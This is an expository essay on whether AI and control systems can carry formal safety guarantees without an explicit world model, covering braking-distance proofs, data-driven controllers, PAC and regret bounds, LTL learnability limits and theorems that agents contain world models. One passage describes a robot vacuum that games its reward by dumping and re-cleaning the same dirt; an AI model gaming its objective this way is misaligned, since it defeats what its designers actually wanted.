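# Whether AI systems can be designed with guaranteed properties without an explicit model

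## What is a guarantee, and what does a model contribute to it?

In engineering, a guarantee is a statement that a system has some property, together with a proof or quantified bound and the assumptions it depends on. A structural engineer can guarantee that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry, and a chip designer can guarantee that a circuit adds correctly. Both usually work from an explicit model, which is a written mathematical description of how the system or its surroundings behave, in a form that people or programs can inspect and reason from.

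Developers build most modern artificial intelligence differently. They take a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and let a program adjust the weights until the network does well on examples or in practice runs. Nobody writes an explicit model of how the network works or how its surroundings will respond to it. Such systems now drive cars, write software and operate other programs for their users, so it matters whether anyone can guarantee anything about them without first supplying that model.

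### Stopping a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears. The automatic braking system takes 0.5 s to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 8 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the reaction time. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a adds a distance of v²/2a, which here is 400/16 = 25 m, so the car stops in 35 m.

The model here is the two rules of motion plus the three numbers. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, might be that the car stops within 40 m of the point where the obstacle came into view. Verification shows that the specification follows from the model. Here it takes two lines of arithmetic, and for larger systems a program does it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which the verifier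 takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and returns yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. If the answer is yes, the verifier sometimes also returns a certificate, such as a proof, that is easier to check than to find.

On ice, the car can brake at only 2 m/s². It still travels 10 m during the reaction time, but braking now takes 400/4 = 100 m, so the car needs 110 m to stop. The earlier proof is still correct for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but this car can't brake that hard on ice.

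*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. On ice φ is false, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The paper also describes another failure, in which ψ holds but the result is still not what anyone wanted. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Verification cannot catch this, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

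### Making the thing fit the model

The reason to trust the figure of 8 m/s² depends on what the model is for. Edward Lee, a Berkeley engineer who works on systems that join computers to physical processes, distinguishes two uses of models in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015). In science, a model has to match the thing it describes, so if a planet strays from its predicted orbit, astronomers correct the prediction. In engineering, the model often comes first, as the design of something that does not exist yet, and the thing has to match the model. If a chip does not carry out its logic diagram, the factory throws away the chip. This works very well for chips, which perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years.

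Lee concludes that any definitive statement about a system, such as that it is stable, safe or on time, is really a statement about a model of that system. He calls this the Kopetz principle, after the engineer who taught it to him. How well the statement holds for the physical system depends on how closely the model matches it, and the match is always approximate. This is why engineers need safety margins. For example, an engineer who has proved that the model of a feedback controller is stable must also prove that it stays stable when the model's parameters change by reasonable amounts.

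A model of the car and its surroundings includes both sides of Lee's distinction between engineering and science. The manufacturer can make the brakes match their model and scrap the ones that don't. But it can't control the road or the weather, so the part of the model that describes them is science and has to match whatever conditions the car meets.

One standard remedy is to widen the model to allow any deceleration between 2 and 8 m/s² and prove the worst case. The guarantee then becomes 110 m on ice and tarmac alike, but the car has to leave that gap even on dry roads, where it could stop sooner. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which concerns agents that work out the rules of a game and then prove things about it, gives a general form of this reasoning. It states that a proof of impossibility carries over from a model to the real environment if the model covers every transition the environment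 can make and keeps the same starting points and goals.

The list of things to widen may be endless. Seshia and colleagues write that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to define all the variables, let alone all the behaviours. A model loose enough to include everything that pedestrians might do will also produce many crashes that could never happen, which makes the verifier's answers useless. Seshia and colleagues suggest that the system should instead monitor the assumptions behind its proof while it runs. For the braking car, that could mean a sensor that estimates grip and a rule that lowers the speed when grip falls. From a little under 11 m/s, the car stops within 35 m even on ice.

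A good model lets people draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but nobody can infer anything about the 121st because no theory connects the table's entries. People trust a pocket calculator because a short theory of the device implies that it works for every pair of numbers, and the tests only have to confirm that theory. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, because its only theory is the list of its weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network.

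The analogy supports a little less than Worden wants it to. Another program could check every entry in a finite table against ordinary long multiplication. That would be a proof, and it would require a precise specification and enough computing time, but no theory of where the table came from.

### Agents, policies and the word "model"

When a system acts repeatedly, each action changes the situation in which it acts next. Engineers call the controller and the thing it controls, taken together, a closed loop. The standard mathematical description of the controller's problem is a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a function P that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor. The discount factor is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards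 count. For the car, the state could be its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the action could be the brake pressure. P would then contain all the effects of the tyres and road on the car's motion.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state; for example, the camera may not show the ice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore uses a partially observable version, in which the agent receives only observations. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In modern AI the policy is often a neural network.

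Engineers who know P can calculate a good policy from it. If they don't know P, they can have a program learn a policy in one of two ways. In model-based learning, the program estimates from experience how the environment responds and uses the estimate to plan or to improve the policy. Control engineers have long done this kind of estimation, which they call system identification. In the simplest case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, s′ = As + Ba + w, and least-squares regression on recorded runs estimates the matrices A and B. In model-free learning, the program improves the policy directly from experience, or learns a value function (an estimate of the total reward still to come from each state), without building a predictor of the environment. Mathematicians who analyse model-free methods still tend to assume that some fixed P exists, which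 is a much weaker assumption about the world than assuming a particular P.

A world model predicts what happens in the environment after each action, but people in machine learning also call any trained network a "model". A language model is a model of text, which assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before. Its basic training target is text rather than the consequences of actions, and anything it has learned about consequences is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it off and reason from it. So it is not an explicit model of any environment, though it may contain an implicit one. Zhu thinks this implicit knowledge may be considerable, given how much text describes events and their effects, but warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

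Others doubt that language models have a world model at all. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that language models have the best world models anyone has yet built. Sutton disagreed, saying that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

Developers can change the training target. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts what an environment will return after an action, such as what an Android phone will show after a tap. This is a world model, but it is not explicit. An explicit model can also be wrong. *Algebraic World Model* cites one written as readable program code that passed a check on sampled transitions with 100% accuracy but still lost because it lacked a key rule.

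### Four strengths of guarantee

Guarantees about the same car can differ a great deal in how much they exclude.

1. A proof for all cases. For every speed up to 20 m/s, every reaction time up to 0.5 s and every deceleration of at least 8 m/s², the car stops within 35 m. A single exception would refute it.
2. A bound with stated confidence. Engineers pick 299 stretches of road at random and the car stops within 35 m on all of them. They can then state with 95% confidence that it would do so on at least 99% of such stretches. (If the true share were below 99%, a clean run of 299 would have a probability of less than 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%.)
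3. A bound on the average. The mean stopping distance is at most 40 m.
4. A promise in the limit of unlimited data or computation. As the number of test runs grows without end, the estimated stopping distance converges on the true one.

In learning theory, the bound with stated confidence takes the form of a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Under this guarantee, what a program learns from finitely many samples is, with a chosen confidence, within a chosen error of the best. Russell and colleagues complained in 2016 that such bounds mostly applied to rather unrealistic settings and required prohibitively many samples even there.

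Guarantees about averages deserve particular suspicion, since training usually aims at averages. Zhu's objective for a general agent, for example, is expected reward, averaged over environments and tasks. Suppose that one stretch of road in twenty is icy, and that a car takes 110 m to stop on ice and 35 m elsewhere. The mean stopping distance is then 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × 110 = 38.75 m, so a promise of at most 40 m on average holds even though one stop in twenty takes 110 m. If we knew only that the mean was at most 40 m, up to 36% of stops might take 110 m or more, because Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its mean at most 1/k of the time.

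A guarantee that holds only in the limit excludes even less, since it is compatible with any behaviour over any finite period. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an explicit world model to guarantee the safety of general AI. It includes such guarantees in its definition, but says a strong guarantee should at least bound how much remains unchecked after a finite time.

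The assumptions behind a guarantee vary separately from its strength, so the list is not a ranking from best to worst. On an icy morning, a proof that assumes dry tarmac is less useful than a 95% bound based on measurements from that morning's road.

### Outputs and outcomes

Suppose that the braking controller is a neural network. An engineer might want to show that the network commands full braking whenever the radar reading is below 35 m. This is an input-output property. It concerns only what the system emits for given inputs, so the engineer can check it using the network alone. The engineer might also want to show that the car never hits an obstacle. This is an outcome property, and inspecting the network alone can't establish it, because the command that stops the car on tarmac sends it into the obstacle on ice. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that without a world model people can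 verify only specifications about inputs and outputs. The gap between input-output properties and outcome properties is wider for a chatbot. An engineer can specify that it never prints a phrase from a given list, which concerns only outputs, but whether its advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who takes it.

Input-output properties also depend partly on assumptions about the world. The 35 m figure, for example, was calculated from the braking model. The proof about the network doesn't use that model, but without it there would be no reason to care about the proof.

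A guarantee about an outcome property does not require a world model. The 299 road tests bounded an outcome without any equation of motion, but the bound holds only if future roads come from the same population as the test roads. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) offers a notation for guarantees that rest on assumptions about data. Traditional verification proves M ⊨ P, "system M satisfies property P", or E, M ⊨ P where the environment E needs to be specified. For a trained network, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for assumptions about the data, including data the network has not yet seen. P only has to hold for the distributions that the real world produces, so somebody must specify which ones those are, and Wing asks how anyone can trust that specification. If D assumes that future roads resemble the test roads, the first frost of the year makes it false, as it did the 8 m/s² assumption.

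Russell and colleagues mention the more modest target of verifying that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This avoids modelling the real environment, but with a trained network, someone must then find out what that knowledge is. Dalrymple and colleagues encounter this problem with the rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, because checking the rule would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box.

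Researchers disagree about how far one can get without an explicit model. Worden holds that nobody can extrapolate with confidence from tests of a large network, so safety has to come from a guard around the network that has its own world model and can veto the network's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect to need a model for the most capable systems, partly because such systems will create conditions that no test covered. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises the opposite worry, that nobody will obtain models and data about the real world accurate enough to support strong guarantees. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) takes a middle position and calls for agents that learn world models that can be formally analysed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that there is no model-free path to general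 agents, because an agent able to generalise to long tasks must have learned a model of its environment.

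## Can a controller be guaranteed from data alone?

For linear systems, an engineer can use a short record of measurements to design a controller and prove that it works, without estimating the system's equations. This relies on what control engineers call the fundamental lemma, a theorem that Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor published in 2005.

In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the current input, with fixed weights. Scaling a recorded run or adding two runs together therefore gives another run that the system could have produced. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) restates the lemma in these terms. If the recorded inputs varied enough, the runs of a given length that the system can produce are exactly the weighted sums of stretches of the recording of that length, so an engineer can use the recording in place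 of the system's equations.

### A controller from two measurements

Suppose a device has one state x, such as the deviation of a temperature from its target, and one input u. Its next state is x′ = ax + bu, but nobody knows a or b. An engineer records two steps, multiplies the values from the first by −0.5, and adds them to the values from the second.

| | State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
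| First measurement | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second measurement | 1.5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the first measurement, the deviation grew from 1 to 1.5 with no input, so the device is unstable on its own. The engineer wants a number K, called the gain, for which the feedback rule u = Kx makes the deviation shrink.

The bottom row describes a step that nobody tried. Because the device is linear, an input of −1 in state 1 would take it to 0.5. A gain of K = −1 produces that input in state 1 and, by linearity, takes any state x to 0.5x. The closed-loop factor is therefore 0.5, and the deviation halves at every step. This proves stability without the engineer having to compute a or b.

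Finding the weights also takes only arithmetic. The combined state has to be 1, so if the second weight is g, the first must be 1 − 1.5g. The combined input is then −g and the combined next state is 1.5 − g. The deviation shrinks if 1.5 − g is between −1 and 1, so any g between 0.5 and 2.5 works. With g = 1.5, the deviation disappears in one step.

With several state variables, one may grow for a while as the others shrink, so the engineer needs another way to show that the system settles. This is usually a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls at every step. De Persis and Tesi put the recorded states, inputs and next states into matrices X, U and X⁺, and look for a matrix Q such that the larger matrix with rows (XQ, X⁺Q) and ((X⁺Q)ᵀ, XQ) is positive definite. This is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve.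 The gain is then K = UQ(XQ)⁻¹, and XQ supplies the Lyapunov function that certifies stability. Every stabilising gain corresponds to some solution Q.

One test used a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, which is unstable without control. Data from 15 steps of random inputs were enough to find a stabilising gain, and the theoretical minimum for a system of that size is 14. The gain that minimises a standard quadratic cost was also computed from data, and it differed by about 10⁻⁷ from the one calculated with the true equations.

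Later work has extended the lemma to linear systems that change over time, and to several short recordings instead of one long one, which helps when an unstable system can't safely run for long. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a controller that replans at every step, using the recording to predict the results of each plan. In the simulation, the controller has to move an object to a goal on flat ground and sees only the object's position. The theory requires at least 51 recorded steps. With 51, the controller behaves just like one that plans with the exact equations, and more data doesn't improve it. With far fewer, the planning problem has no solution.

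### What the proof takes for granted

The proof for the two-measurement controller assumes that the device is linear everywhere. If the device instead follows x′ = 1.5x + u up to x = 1.5 and x′ = 3x + u beyond that, both measurements still fit it. But from state 2, a gain of −1 takes it to 6 − 2 = 4, then to 8, and so on without limit. The guarantee fails because the proof's assumption is false, as with the braking proof on ice.

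Most smooth systems are approximately linear close to a resting point. De Persis and Tesi use this to stabilise some nonlinear systems by treating the departure from linearity as a small disturbance. They used five samples of a simulated pendulum, taken within about 6 degrees of upright, to compute a gain that balances it. Their theorem guarantees stability only near the upright position and does not give the size of the safe region. Applying it also requires a bound on the nonlinearity, which has to come from knowledge of the physics. The method still found good gains when the data ranged up to 28 degrees from upright, although the theorem's condition sometimes failed there.

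In a later review, De Persis and Tesi still describe data-driven control of nonlinear systems as an open question. According to Schoellig and colleagues, many existing results require a list of the nonlinear functions in the system's equations. When they put their simulated object on bumpy ground and added measurement noise, the controller needed more data and never fully eliminated its error.

The recorded inputs also have to vary enough. Suppose the gain of −1 had already been running when the engineer took the measurements. The device would have gone from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, with inputs of −1 and −0.5. These data fit a = 1.5 and b = 1, but they fit a = 0.5 and b = 0 equally well, which would mean the input has no effect. A controller that is working well produces exactly this kind of data. De Persis and Tesi mention adding a varying test signal to the controller's commands to fix this.

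The designer may also need to know the system's order, n, which is the number of state variables. If the heater's walls also store heat, one temperature reading doesn't give the whole state. De Persis and Tesi handle hidden variables by using the last n inputs and outputs in place of the state. In their example of two carts joined by a spring, mechanics gives n = 4 even if the spring's stiffness is unknown. Engineers can also estimate n from data.

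Finally, suppose that noise adds an unknown push w, no larger than e in size, to each step, so that x′ = ax + bu + w. The weighted sum then contains −0.5 times the first push plus the second, which is at most 1.5e in size. The true closed-loop factor therefore lies within 1.5e of 0.5, and the device is still stable as long as e is below one third. But the engineer can't establish that limit on e from the two measurements and has to know it from another source.

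Bounds of this kind tend to be stricter than necessary. De Persis and Tesi's method consistently found stabilising gains with noise of around 0.01 in the reactor's measurements, but their theorem could guarantee stability only for noise of around 0.0001.

### Learning from reward

Few systems that interest AI researchers are linear, so learning theorists often start from an unknown Markov decision process, in which the learner knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities P.

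The best-known model-free method is Q-learning. The program keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for the previous state and the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new state.

Methods like this can have guarantees. In 2006 Strehl and colleagues gave a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee on the discounted reward earned by delayed Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that updates a value estimate only after collecting a batch of samples for it.

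*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) bounds the regret of Q-learning on tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, H. Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. With S states, A actions and T total steps, a version of Q-learning that favours little-tried actions has a regret of order √(H³SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If H = 10, S = 100, A = 5 and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the average loss per step is about √(500,000/T), ignoring constants too. This is 0.1 after 50 million steps and 0.01 after 5 billion. The best possible model-based method could improve on this bound by a factor of at most √H, or about three in this example.

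These guarantees require no explicit model, but they are useful only for small tables. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰, which is too many states for the bound to be useful. For such inputs, developers replace the table with a neural network, which Jin and colleagues' proof does not cover. The guarantees also cover only average reward.

In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) found a larger penalty for doing without a model. They studied linear systems with random disturbances and a quadratic cost. Their first task was to estimate a given controller's long-run cost from each starting state, using one run of T steps. The model-based method fits the closed-loop matrix by least squares and calculates the cost from it. The model-free method fits the cost function directly to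 the states and costs along the run.

For long runs, the model-free method always has the larger expected squared error. For one family of systems with n state variables, its error is at least of order n³/T, while the model-based error is at most of order n²/T. Ignoring constants, the model-free method would therefore need about 20 times as much data as the model-based method to reach the same accuracy on a system with 20 state variables. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can beat n²/T by more than a constant factor on systems of this type.

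Tu and Recht's second task was to find a good controller. The model-free method was policy gradient, which repeatedly tries a gain with some random variation and adjusts it according to the resulting costs. It needed more samples than the model-based method, by a multiple that grows polynomially with the numbers of state variables and inputs. In general, nobody can guarantee that policy gradient reaches the best controller, so to make the comparison possible they chose simple systems in which the best controller cancels the state at every step.

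The comparison favors model-based learning in one respect, because Tu and Recht fit a linear model to a system that is itself linear. Practitioners usually expect model-free methods to need more data but eventually find better policies, since errors in a model can lead to worse policies. A linear model of a linear system can still be imprecise, but it has no errors that come from assuming the wrong form.

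### Goals with no deadline

It is hard to write a reward that captures what a designer wants, so some researchers instead write goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". A designer can specify that a pole must always stay up, that a car must eventually reach the top of a hill, or that a pendulum must eventually swing up and stay there. The learner then tries to maximise the probability of meeting the goal.

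*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner can have a PAC guarantee in every environment for a goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL) if and only if the goal is finitary. A goal is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has definitely either met it or failed it. For example, keeping a pole up for the next 100 steps is finitary, but keeping it up forever is not, because a pole that is still up may fall later.

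The argument uses two very simple environments. Each has a start state, a good state and a bad state, and the learner can't leave the good or the bad state once it gets there. In one environment, action 1 leads from the start to the good state with probability p, and action 2 leads to the bad state with probability p. Otherwise the learner stays at the start. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The goal is to reach the good state eventually. A learner that always chooses the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep trying forever, while one that always chooses the wrong action fails with probability 1.

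Until the learner leaves the start state in at least one trial, its experience is the same in both environments, so it can only guess which one it is in. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both.

If p is one in a billion, the probability that a million training steps include a revealing transition is at most 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, which is about 0.001. So with probability at least 0.999, the training data contain no evidence about which action is right.

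More generally, Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) steps to keep its probability of failure at or below δ. For δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁹, this is about 2.3 billion steps. If the learner knew p, the only difficulty would be the number of steps. But it doesn't know p, and for any number of steps, some value of p is small enough to make that number insufficient. Yang and colleagues extend the result to every goal that is not finitary by building, for each one, a pair of environments in which meeting the goal is equivalent to reaching the good state.

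They also ran several published learning algorithms on the two environments, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed far more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

Building a model from the data does not help, because the theorem also covers model-based learners, and even learners that can put the system into any state and sample what happens next.

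Safety requirements often take the form "this must never happen", and guarantees from data alone fail for these in the same way. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an example in which the goal is never to leave the start state. Action a always stays there, and action b leaves with probability p. If p is one in a billion, a learner that has tried b a million times will almost certainly have seen no difference between the two. Yet choosing a forever meets the goal with probability 1, and choosing b forever meets it with probability 0, because b has the same positive chance of leaving at every step and so eventually leaves.

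A deadline mostly removes the difficulty. Over 1,000 steps, b fails with a probability of only about one in a million, so mistaking b for a makes almost no difference. If training is long enough compared with the deadline, a transition too rare to appear in training is also too rare to matter much. Discounting has a similar effect. If every step in the start state earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, action a is worth 100 in total and action b about 99.99999.

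No machine runs forever, so a designer can always replace "never collide" with "do not collide within 15 years". The new goal is finitary, which makes the learning problem possible but still extremely long. A controller that runs continuously and acts ten times a second makes about 4.7 billion decisions in 15 years. Over that many steps, an accident with a one-in-a-billion chance per step has a 99% chance of happening, but a million steps of training will almost certainly not reveal it.

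### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

It helps if the designer knows a minimum probability for every possible transition, such as 0.01. If a particular transition has not occurred in 459 tries of an action from the same state, the learner can then rule it out with 99% confidence, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The learner can gradually map which transitions are possible and use the map to check whether the system can ever reach a bad state.

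Perez and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the recurrence time. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it then keeps revisiting every state in the group. The recurrence time is the number of steps within which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state in such a group twice, which is enough to determine its behavior from then on. If the designer supplies the recurrence time, the number of samples that Perez and colleagues' algorithm needs is polynomial in that time, the numbers of states and actions, and the required accuracy and confidence.

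When the designer knows only a lower bound on the probabilities, Perez and colleagues can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time. With three states, a lower bound of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the recurrence time is at most about 18 million steps. With ten states, it is at most about 6 × 10²¹. The true recurrence time may be far shorter than these worst-case bounds, but someone would have to know that to rely on a shorter time.

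Their algorithm also explores by treating every action it has not yet tried often enough as if it led to success, so its policy tries those actions. When the goal is that something must never happen, this means trying actions that might cause it. Such a learner has to train in a simulator or somewhere else where failure does no harm. Keeping it safe while it learns requires further assumptions. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about the structure of the dynamics.

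*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns to reach a target state without knowing the floor, though its guarantee is weaker. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that the floor is 1/2ᵏ and limits both the error and the failure probability to at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the assumed floor falls below the true one, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Later, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within that error must be optimal. Because the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

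This is stronger than ordinary convergence, in which the policies may keep getting closer to the best one without ever reaching it. But the algorithm doesn't indicate when it has found the best policy. If the true floor is one in a billion, the guesses are too high until stage 30, and someone who doesn't know the floor can't tell when they have become low enough. The theorem therefore wouldn't help a regulator decide whether to approve the policy from stage 10.

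Another option is to keep the same learner and weaken the goal. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) adds discounting to temporal logic, so that events in the distant future count for less. This removes the sensitivity to tiny probabilities that prevents PAC learning. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition for learnable goals. Roughly, a long enough stretch of any run must determine the goal's value to any desired precision. Discounted reward meets this condition, but a requirement that something never happen does not.

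A discounted "never" is a different requirement from a strict one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an accident 1,000 steps from now counts for less than 1/20,000 as much as it would now. A policy that is certain to cause an accident eventually can therefore have an almost perfect score. This may be acceptable for a robot that does short tasks and restarts after each one, but not for the cooling system of a reactor that must never melt down.

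### What counts as a model

De Persis and Tesi emphasise that their method identifies no parametric model of the system, although one can be recovered from the same data. In the two-measurement example, the first line of the table gives a = 1.5, and the second line then gives b = 1. More generally, De Persis and Tesi show that a least-squares formula gives the matrices A and B exactly whenever noise-free recordings of states and inputs are varied enough for their method. *An Efficient Data-Driven Framework for Linear Quadratic Output Feedback Control* (2025) accordingly describes sufficiently varied data as enabling a "non-parametric full characterization" of the system.

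So it is a bit misleading to call this control without a model. The two measurements, together with the statement that the device is linear and has one state variable, form a written description that a program can reason from, which is an explicit model, if an unusual-looking one. The engineer has only skipped estimating a and b.

The guarantee relies heavily on the assumption of linearity, which extends measurements at only two states, 1 and 1.5, to every other state. The learner in an unknown Markov decision process has only a complete list of states and the much weaker assumption that some fixed P exists. These are enough for guarantees about discounted reward, but "never" goals also need something like the lower bound on the probabilities.

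Data alone can't establish a minimum probability for events that can occur. A million steps without an accident would be unsurprising whether the accident was impossible or had a one-in-a-billion chance at each step. The designer has to get the minimum from another source, such as knowledge of how the device works, and that knowledge is already part of a model.

Schoellig and colleagues compare the main families of learning-based control methods in a table of the prior knowledge each needs and the closed-loop guarantees it can give. Methods that compute a gain directly from data can guarantee stability if the system is linear or a list of suitable nonlinear functions is available. Model-free reinforcement learning needs only a reward function and a definition of the states and actions, and the table lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

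## Does an agent trained without a model contain one anyway?

Model-free reinforcement learning doesn't produce an explicit model of the environment, but an agent may still learn how its environment works without being trained to predict anything. If someone could turn that knowledge into a table of transition probabilities, they could use the table to check the agent's plans. This would be a general method only if every capable agent had to contain such knowledge, which people have disagreed about for more than fifty years.

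### Regulators and doorstops

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator of any system has to be a model of it. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable state, as a thermostat does with a room. They used "model" to mean something that behaves like a simplified version of the system. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

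Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than this. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) says that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". *General agents contain world models* is more critical, arguing that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby call this rule for choosing actions a model, even though it could prescribe the same action in every state.

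Control engineers have a related result called the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Suppose regular waves roll a ship from side to side, and a stabiliser cancels the roll completely. Once the ship is level, the stabiliser has no error to react to, but it must still push against the next wave. It can do that only if something inside it oscillates in time with the waves.

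According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the principle assumes that the controller brings the system to its target from any starting state and then runs without feedback. Many ordinary controllers violate the second condition. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within some margin of its target has to keep reacting to the noise. The usual version also assumes that, once the system has settled, the state of the disturbance determines the state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify.

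The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can act intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without an internal representation of its surroundings. Researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues try to reconcile the two positions. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can then assign each of the agent's internal states a "belief", which is the set of environment states that can accompany that state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and senses, so every good regulator has a model in this sense.

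However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its only "belief", that the door is somewhere in the range where the doorstop holds it, never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers. Such a model would also be useless in a safety argument, since nobody could learn anything about doors by studying the doorstop.

### Questions that reveal a model

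In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a theorem about a more useful kind of model, the environment's transition probabilities. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

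The agent takes a goal as an input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

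Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between two options. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3, and a questioner wants to find that probability. The questioner gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. If it starts by turning left, the door must open at most k times in the next 50 pushes. If it starts by turning right, the door must open more than k times. The robot's first move shows which result it treats as more likely.

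| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 | right |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | right |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | left |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 | left |

As the questioner raises k, the best possible robot switches from right to left at k = 15, which suggests a probability of about 15/50 = 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because at both 14 and 15 the worse move's chance of success is less than 0.9 times the better move's. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 14, 15 or 16. The questioner needs only the first move each time, so the robot never has to push the door.

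Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent that pursues only immediate goals need not narrow down the transition probabilities at all. In their example, every action has the same chance of reaching the target at the next step. Any choice is then optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the chance can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then applied a simplified version of the procedure to them. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth beyond about 100 hardly helped. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the method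 still worked fairly well on average.

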